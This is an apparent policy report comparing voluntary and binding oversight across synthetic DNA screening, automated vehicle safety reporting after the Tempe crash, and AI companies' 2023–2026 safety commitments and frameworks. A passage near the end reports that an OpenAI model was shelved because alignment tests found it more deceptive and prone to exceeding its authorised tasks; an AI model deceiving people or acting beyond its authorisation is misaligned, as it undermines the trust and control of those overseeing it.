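Sellers must screen all orders of at least 50 nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screening service has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control how their staff buy DNA.

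Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that the change from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news story based on the *Science* report, also relays several criticisms. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange these machines, but they don't have to. Endy worried that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

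The policy also applies only to recipients of federal research money. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Companies that sell to customers with and without federal funding may screen everyone, since running two systems is awkward, but a company whose customers all lack federal funding has no new reason to screen.

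Publishing the names of approved sellers also creates a risk. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, says the health department will keep a public list. Researchers need the list to follow the rules, and it rewards companies that screen. But IFP had argued against such lists five months earlier because they help a malicious buyer work out which companies to avoid. A law covering every seller would mostly remove this problem within the country, since no company could legally be left off the list.

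### Bills in Congress and moves abroad

The main bill for such a law is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Department of Commerce to write binding rules for all companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States, whether or not their customers have federal grants. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, notes that the bill provides for audits and tests that imitate a malicious buyer. Companies that broke the rules would face penalties.

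The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee, and Congress has not passed it. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in August 2026. In November NTI urged the sponsors to combine the two bills and aim for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

States have done less. A 2022 California law requires one of the state's two public university systems to adopt guidance on buying from companies with safeguards. Maryland legislators had proposed a stricter system in 2021, with certification and fines of up to $1,000 a day. A technology trade group objected that screening needed federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws. The bill's backers withdrew it, and five years later there is still no federal law.

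The European Union may be the first to make screening mandatory. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Member states would audit them, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 and has since named mandatory screening as a priority. IFP cites a British analysis that estimated £3.50 of benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. Most of the benefits come from preventing pandemics, and nobody can estimate precisely how many screening would prevent. A New Zealand bill with screening requirements has stalled over its unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has about a third of the world's companies that make gene-length DNA and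 no national screening policy, although some of its largest manufacturers belong to the consortium.

### Why the industry wants binding rules

In June 2026 leaders of US DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping compulsory. FAI helped organise the letter, and its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) says the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, had supported earlier bills.

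The companies that voluntarily screen DNA orders are asking for a law that requires screening, although companies usually volunteer to avoid a law. They want one because they already pay for screening, so a law would add relatively little to their costs while forcing their cheaper competitors to spend the same money. It would also protect the industry's reputation. After a disaster involving synthetic DNA, customers and legislators might well blame every manufacturer, as the public blamed every chemical company after Bhopal. A company that followed an official standard would also find it easier to show in court that it had been careful.

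The companies also have reasons to prefer a law they helped to shape. A 2004 US law against making smallpox virus defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless one in smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers feared that they could unknowingly help a customer commit a serious crime, which was one reason they organised in 2006. If they press for a workable law now, they may avoid a worse one written in a hurry after an attack.

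### The case against a mandate

The industry's support is also a reason for suspicion. Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over many orders, so strict rules could drive out small competitors. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour binding rules, accept this risk. The danger depends on the cost of compliance, which free software and cheaper customer checks have reduced. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards can support innovation and prevent large companies from capturing the rules. Public standards that any screening service can meet would help, because small sellers could then buy a screening service instead of building their own.

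Other opponents doubt that screening prevents much harm. Epstein and colleagues describe a school of thought that considers it largely for show because universities already supervise dangerous research. Building a virus also takes skills that are hard to learn from written instructions, and there are other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen. These are reasons not to rely on screening alone. But university supervision doesn't cover buyers outside universities, and AI may be making the necessary skills easier to acquire.

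Some members of Congress would rather improve voluntary standards. *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, the House Science Committee's summary of a competing bill, describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation." The binding rules and the tests both depend on better standards, which would also help companies that want to screen well but would not give other companies a reason to screen.

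The US guidance went unchanged for 13 years, which weakens the argument that guidance adapts faster than law. NTI's preferred law would make the Department of Commerce review its rules every two years. A better objection to a mandate is that it can come too early. If nobody can reliably measure whether a screening system works, companies may spend money on passing inspections without making anyone safer. Mehta and Hopkins think NIST's new benchmarks are good enough to prevent this. NIST will have to show that they are when it begins verifying screening services under the November policy.

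## Safety self-assessments for automated vehicles

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check each order against a list of known dangers, but developers of automated vehicles had no comparable test of whether a car drove safely enough. The US road safety regulator therefore invited them to explain in their own words how they were dealing with safety, but most did not. In 2021 the regulator ordered them to report crashes, and it has since received thousands of reports.

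### What the guidance asked for

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles, while the states regulate how people use them on public roads. None of NHTSA's standards covered automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least in certain places or conditions. In September 2016 NHTSA published a policy under which developers would send it an assessment of their systems' safety. The agency expected submissions to be voluntary but said it might require them later.

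NHTSA replaced the policy a year later with *Automated Driving Systems*, which offered "a nonregulatory approach" and encouraged developers to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment on 12 subjects. These included how the vehicle detects and responds to objects, where and when it can drive itself, and what it does if something fails. The 2016 policy had also covered privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. The free-market think tank CEI welcomed their removal in *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, partly because nobody agreed on the right ethical framework.

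The guidance listed topics for companies to discuss but set no standard for a good answer, and NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* suggested only summary information. The agency listed the finished documents on its website but neither approved nor graded them. It wanted them to build public trust by showing that companies were thinking about safety. The programme was therefore mainly meant to gain credibility, but it had no outside verification.

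### How many companies took part

By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted a self-assessment, while 62 had permits to test automated vehicles in California, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency. The following year the numbers were 23 and 66, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. Participation thus rose from about 26% to 35%, though the true share may have been lower because the California totals left out companies that tested only in other states.

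A self-assessment costs little to write, so expense probably doesn't explain the low numbers. Companies had little to gain from publishing one, because most were still testing their vehicles and had few customers to impress, and NHTSA was not preparing a compulsory rule.

The documents varied widely in their subjects and level of detail. NTSB investigator Ensar Becic described some as "quite detailed and technical" and others as "marketing brochures," though this was his impression rather than a systematic grading. Without common measures, readers could not have used the documents to rank the companies by safety.

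### The Tempe crash

Uber had not yet published a safety self-assessment when, on 18 March 2018, a Volvo it had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its test drivers routinely met jaywalkers.

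The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent sudden stops for false alarms and relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over, but she had been looking at her phone.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and in autumn 2017 had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Tests suggested that the factory braking might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

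The NTSB concluded that the driver's distraction was the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture," Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did.

Uber's safety practices looked much better on paper than in practice. It banned phone use, pointed a camera at the driver and had a drug-testing policy. But managers rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's. Uber never tested her for drugs, even after the crash. A self-assessment written beforehand could have truthfully listed all three measures, so publishing one would probably not have prevented the crash. The federal guidance was also weak on the most relevant point, since it only "encouraged" companies to consider whether monitoring the driver's attention was "reasonable and appropriate."

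Uber stopped testing after the crash and published a self-assessment that November. It resumed testing in December with two people in each car, a top speed of 25 mph and the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reports that the company promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information. These improvements followed a death, a federal investigation and the suspension of Uber's testing in Arizona, so the voluntary guidance did little to cause them.

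The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require self-assessments from anyone testing on public roads and check whether each plan contained adequate safeguards. It also asked Arizona to have experts review a company's safety plan before allowing tests. When the NTSB finished its report, 20 months after the crash, other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

### Pennsylvania's voluntary permits

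Pennsylvania had more success with a voluntary scheme. In July 2018 it invited developers to apply for a testing permit. Applicants had to confirm that they met 12 safety criteria and submit either their federal self-assessment or a plan for managing risks. State officials reviewed the applications and asked every applicant for more information before approving any.

The state did not require a permit for testing, but all six companies testing there had one. Officials told the NTSB that companies wanted the state's approval, which was valuable because the state could refuse it. NHTSA, by contrast, treated a careful company that sent a detailed self-assessment the same as one that sent a brochure.

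Pennsylvania's experience suggests that review can raise participation in a voluntary programme, even though it makes joining harder. But six companies are too few to prove much, and the scheme began four months after the Tempe crash, when any developer would have wanted to look responsible. The NTSB also noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether state policies made testing safer.

### The argument for waiting

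NHTSA turned down the NTSB's recommendations in March 2020, saying that developers had not agreed on how to judge safety from the information in a self-assessment (NHTSA 2020). It called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider when there was more agreement.

Regulators can fix a standard too early. Brookings warns that a law written around one technology can backfire if a better one soon appears. A poorly chosen measure can also encourage dangerous behaviour. California requires companies to report how often their automated systems disengage and a human takes over. Critics object that a company can improve its figures by letting the system keep driving when it should hand over.

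But Brookings makes an exception for automated vehicles, because their failures can kill people and they take long enough to develop that regulators can keep up. The NTSB also accepted that a standard for how well a system perceives the road would be hard to write, but it was asking NHTSA to review companies' plans for testing, including how they supervised their drivers. That required much less agreement about the technology, and the engineering society SAE had published guidelines on training and supervising test drivers in 2015. So NHTSA's argument was a good reason not to set a driving test for automated vehicles in 2020, but a weaker reason not to check whether companies supervised their test drivers.

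### Compulsory crash reports

*Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (Federal Register, 2020) shows that by December 2020 NHTSA was considering compulsory reporting alongside voluntary measures. On 29 June 2021 the agency issued an order requiring reports of crashes, which are much easier to define than safe driving. It did not have to wait for Congress because existing law already allowed it to demand information about possible safety defects.

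The order applies to companies that NHTSA names, including carmakers, software developers and operators of automated fleets. It covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and brake but needs a human to supervise it constantly. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. A 2023 amendment introduced a five-day deadline for some less serious ones, as Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, explain. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025:

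| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage | Report the following month, with some exceptions for minor damage | No report |

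A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order named 106 companies as of May 2026. NHTSA estimated in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would receive about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. EPA's compulsory rule on nanomaterials, by comparison, had produced 90 notifications in about eight years. Crashes are more common than new nanomaterials, but the rules also differ in design. NHTSA tells each company directly that it must report, and it deliberately defines a crash so broadly that even an unverified allegation counts. Other people also notice crashes, so the agency can look for missing reports in police records, news stories and complaints from drivers.

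NHTSA publishes the crash data every month. Every company answers the same questions, so anyone can compare how many serious crashes companies have reported and what their vehicles hit. The self-assessments never allowed that comparison. Companies can still ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether it was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. These could be among the most useful details for understanding why a car crashed.

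Before the 2025 amendment, one of Donald Trump's transition teams recommended scrapping the crash reporting programme, according to a Reuters story cited in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the programme but said the changes did little about companies that failed to report crashes. The current order lasts three years, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. Some newer AI laws also require companies to report serious incidents.

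### What crash reports can and cannot settle

Crash reports help NHTSA decide what to investigate. The agency says reports on driver assistance alone have informed numerous investigations. The crash reports are much less useful for deciding which company's vehicles are safest, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive.

Crash counts are hard to compare without mileage. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 20 over 2 million. The first has five times as many crashes, but only two per million miles, while the second has ten. Even these rates could mislead if one fleet drove mostly on quiet suburban roads and the other in crowded city centres. King and Lenox could compare chemical plants fairly because they were able to adjust emissions for each plant's size. Several commenters asked for changes to the crash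 data in 2026, but NHTSA replied that the order was an early warning system, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that collecting mileage would add to the burden.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. The 2025 amendment removed many minor crashes from the data, so a fall in reports after June of that year doesn't necessarily mean driving became safer. Before then, several companies might report the same crash. Companies differ in how much they know about crashes. Automated vehicles usually record and transmit detailed data, while a carmaker may not hear about a crash involving driver assistance unless someone complains.

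Crash data omit some dangerous behaviour because it doesn't cause a crash. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, had recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses.

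Crash reports also come after the harm has occurred. The NTSB had asked for a check on companies' safeguards before the companies tested vehicles on public roads, but the 2021 order did not provide one.

### Federal rules in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has kept compulsory crash reporting while loosening rules that could slow the spread of driverless vehicles. In April 2025, alongside the amended order, it made vehicles built in the United States eligible for a programme of exemptions from safety standards, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. That autumn it proposed allowing blue-green lights to identify driverless vehicles, according to Garner-Bunch's *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*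 (2026).

NHTSA is also working on the kind of standard it considered premature in 2020. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency would define what automated vehicles must be able to do on the road and develop tests for this. It planned to begin by asking for comments and hoped to finish before Trump's term ends in January 2029, more than 12 years after the first voluntary guidance.

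The long delay partly supports NHTSA's claim that good tests are hard to design. It also shows how long a voluntary programme can last when the regulator waits for agreement before replacing it. Even a finished rule can be delayed. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers until 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet a binding standard for automatic emergency braking. Morrison said the technology had progressed more slowly than expected, while the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Uber's Volvo had a form of this technology in 2018, but no federal rule required Uber to leave it on.

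## AI company promises of 2023 and 2024 and how far they were kept

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, and in May 2024 sixteen companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul. As with the self-assessments for automated vehicles, no official had the job of checking what the companies did. Outside researchers have since checked some of it. On average, companies could show publicly that they had done about half of what they promised the White House. Ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories published the safety policy they had promised, but several leading companies later weakened their pledges to stop if a model became too dangerous.

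### The White House commitments

The first seven companies to make the promises were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text in three pages. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

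Red-teaming means looking for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it do something harmful. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model without the company's safeguards.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they can't easily judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, with outside experts | Whether the company describes its tests | Whether the tests were thorough |
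| 2. Share information about risks with companies and governments | Whether it belongs to a forum for this | What it tells the other members |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Very little | Whether a thief could get in |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a reward scheme covers AI | Whether the company fixes the flaws |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Whether the output carries a mark | How well the mark survives editing |
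| 6. Report what models can and can't do | Whether a report exists | What the company left out |
| 7. Prioritise research on risks to society | Whether it publishes research | Whether it does enough |
| 8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Whether it has such projects | Whether it does enough |

Some promises leave public evidence when a company keeps them. For instance, a reward for reporting flaws only works if outsiders know about it. Companies usually keep the details of how they protect model weights secret, so only someone with inside access could check, and the companies did not agree to give anyone that access. The seventh promise includes "protecting children," which even an inspector could not assess, because the text sets no standard for it.

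The promises about particular models were also narrow. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then available, so they did not apply to a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. When the second group of companies signed, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best.

### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check. It divides the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company received a point only if it had published evidence itself by the end of 2024, so leaks and news reports did not count.

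Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, though two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the promises' vague wording, so the companies may well have been unsure what they had agreed to do.

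OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, was last with 13%. The average was 52% to 54%, depending on the version of the paper.

The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right, because with 11 zeros and no company above 67%, the average could not exceed 21%.

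The score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%, and eight companies scored zero. This is arguably the more worrying result, because a company may have good reasons to hide how it guards its weights but none to hide a reward scheme that outsiders must know about to use. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

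### What the scores leave out

A score based on disclosure can understate how well a company kept its promises. The companies had agreed to publish evidence only under the sixth promise. A company might guard its model weights very well, say nothing about it and score zero. Some may also have given governments information that the companies were not free to make public.

The scores can also be too high. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated content, but many got full marks because they did not make models that produce sound or images. The eight companies that did averaged 84%. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to the same government consortium, whether or not they shared anything useful there. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps even when a company did something else that worked against them. Meta got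 the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies described their own records even more generously. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with encouraging outsiders to find flaws, but did not say that its reward scheme covered its AI systems.

The study doesn't show whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers. The study includes no companies that declined to sign and no scores from before July 2023. King and Lenox had both comparisons for Responsible Care.

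### Early and late signatories

The first seven companies averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. The extra two months probably explain little of the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Some of the later companies hardly develop models, so they have few model weights to protect.

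Companies' scores matched membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, more closely than date of signing. The forum's six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, below the average for the later group. The forum publishes technical reports to help members carry out this kind of promise, which may have raised their scores. But most members are also very large companies, with more staff to write and publish policies.

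### The Seoul commitments

At the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. This promise was easy to check, because the British testing institute would know whether it had access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to provide access in late April 2024.

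The next summit, in Seoul, produced a more precise text. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), copied in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company also promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and make it possible to tell whether a model had crossed one. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

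Anyone can check whether a company published a framework on time, but it is much harder to know, before a model crosses a threshold, whether the company would stop. Companies choose their own thresholds, and the text lets them change their approach later as long as they publish their reasons.

Four more companies joined after the summit. Some of the additions, including Chinese companies, became public on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, reported. About a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with frameworks, though xAI's was only a draft. METR is an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from December 2025, names the same 12:

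| | Signed at Seoul | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| **Published a framework** | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| **Published something narrower** | IBM, Samsung | |
| **Published no framework** | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Sixty per cent of the signatories kept the promise that was easiest to check, and the others still had not kept it ten months after the deadline.

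Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already started publishing frameworks before the Seoul summit, so theirs can't be credited to it. Of the other 13 original signatories, seven published one. Most of the voluntary schemes for nanotechnology or automated vehicles did worse. A clear task, a public list of signatories and a deadline probably helped. Writing a policy also takes fairly little effort, and companies could see that legislators were interested in requiring one, as some now do.

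### What reviewers make of the frameworks

Some of the published frameworks do not cover everything the company promised. METR found that by December 2025, all 12 frameworks described safeguards for models in use and 11 covered the security of model weights, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Only nine specified when the company would halt its plans to deploy a model, which is fewer than half of the 20 companies that had promised to stop in extreme cases.

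The most recent independent review is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to early June. Anthropic got a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The grades reflect the experts' judgement of what a good framework should contain, so they measure quality more than compliance.

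The panel found that few thresholds were numerical, so it is hard to say what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. At OpenAI, senior leaders can overrule the group that advises them on safety. Google DeepMind did not make clear who could stop a release. Reviewers credited Anthropic's framework for its detail and for having a third party check that the company follows its procedures.

Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no framework more than two years after signing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had recorded Z.ai as having published one, but METR and the institute itself, in a later index, both found none. The institute's 2025 table also described xAI's policy as substantially implemented, based on xAI's answers to a survey. In 2026 the expert panel found that nothing in the policy linked its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, so the thresholds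 were not binding in practice.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into levels, with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) meant for models that could help someone with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It left the higher levels mostly undefined.

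Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed much of this. The comparison below draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards are inadequate** | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| **Protecting weights from foreign states** | Anthropic's own commitment at a higher level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
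| **If competitors have weaker safeguards** | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger ones |
| **AI that automates AI research** | Show that risks are acceptable once a model can replace a junior researcher | A much higher threshold, and no promise to show this |
| **Reports on risk** | Mainly reports on individual models | Overall assessments every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

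The company kept its existing safeguards and made some new promises. It will try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding," and grades its own progress on them.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The company had expected clear evidence of danger to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Federal politics had turned against regulation. No company could yet meet the strongest security standard, which was meant to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services.

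The main argument is that if Anthropic paused alone, it might fall behind less careful developers, and the world would be no safer. This is a free-rider problem, and as with DNA screening, one company's extra care can't offset the risk from its competitors. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to pause.

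Critics have focused on trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many promises, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. One Future of Life Institute reviewer thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Williams and Freund were also negative at first but changed their minds. They point out that a footnote had always let Anthropic loosen its rules in some circumstances. In 2023 the footnote applied only in an "extreme emergency," but the second version of the rules widened it to cover any case where a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise was therefore weaker than many people believed, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Williams and Freund prefer an honest change to a promise that the company would have broken.

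That is a fair defence of the revision, but it is also a reason to doubt promises of this kind. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, so nobody will find out whether it would have paused. It published its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. But the new policy may not fit the rest of the Seoul text, because the companies' promise to stop in extreme cases made no exception for what competitors were doing. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of the policy by July 2026.

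### Revisions at other companies

Other companies besides Anthropic also weakened their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI changed its framework so that it can adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the promises to pause that were in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta weakened its own.

The same companies expanded their frameworks in other ways. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and risks from models it uses internally. Meta's describes potential dangers in more detail and has added provisions on losing control of AI. In general, companies have promised to study and report more risks while giving themselves more freedom to decide what to do about them. This is roughly what Segerson's model would predict, since reporting costs companies much less than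 pausing.

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But no company offered to go first, and they would stop only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and everyone could verify it. Conditional promises can solve a free-rider problem if someone brings the parties together and checks on them, but otherwise each company can wait indefinitely for the rest.

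### When companies accepted a cost

Companies have sometimes given up money or time for safety. The best evidence that a written promise caused this is Anthropic's decision to switch on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The company says that, to comply with its policy, it developed AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It applied the safeguards even though it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the policy's threshold.

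This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its policy worked. But the order of events supports it, because the company had described these safeguards in detail before it had a model that needed them. The safeguards also turned out to be affordable. The promises Anthropic withdrew in 2026 covered higher levels that it had barely defined and expected to be far more expensive.

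According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract early in 2026 because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. The company kept its existing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which it had set itself, independently of the White House and Seoul commitments. It kept them during a period when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use.

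OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is harder to trace to a promise. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

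Shelving a trained model is expensive, although OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model fits the general promise in the White House commitments to test models before release. But safety frameworks mainly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the reported problem was bad behaviour. OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and the company already faced lawsuits over deaths that families blamed on its chatbot. The news also came the day before AI companies signed a new accord with President Trump. A written internal standard probably mattered, since staff needed something to measure the model against, but there is little sign that the public promises of 2023 and 2024 were decisive.

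Anthropic's delay of a training run is different, because the model did not yet exist and could not have disappointed customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the company's model weights and the alignment of the new model, and said no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects such as alignment.

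A six-week delay matters in an industry where, by Amodei's estimate, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic could still sell its existing models, so any financial cost will come later. Only Anthropic knows how firm the November date was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment but notes that at other times it doesn't.

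No promise in force required the delay. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause, and its published goals for security and alignment were not binding. Amodei wrote that the company had only recently decided to require a higher standard for the next generation of models. His public statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, better explains the delay. He had argued there that companies must improve their models more slowly. If Anthropic had then started its next training run on schedule, critics and its own staff would have had good reason to ask whether he meant it.

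## The White House accord of September 2026

Amodei was also among the representatives of six AI companies who joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary promises, at a White House lunch on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 had not agreed to let anyone check them from the inside. Those that signed the accord agreed to bring in an independent auditor, but there is no penalty for a company that doesn't.

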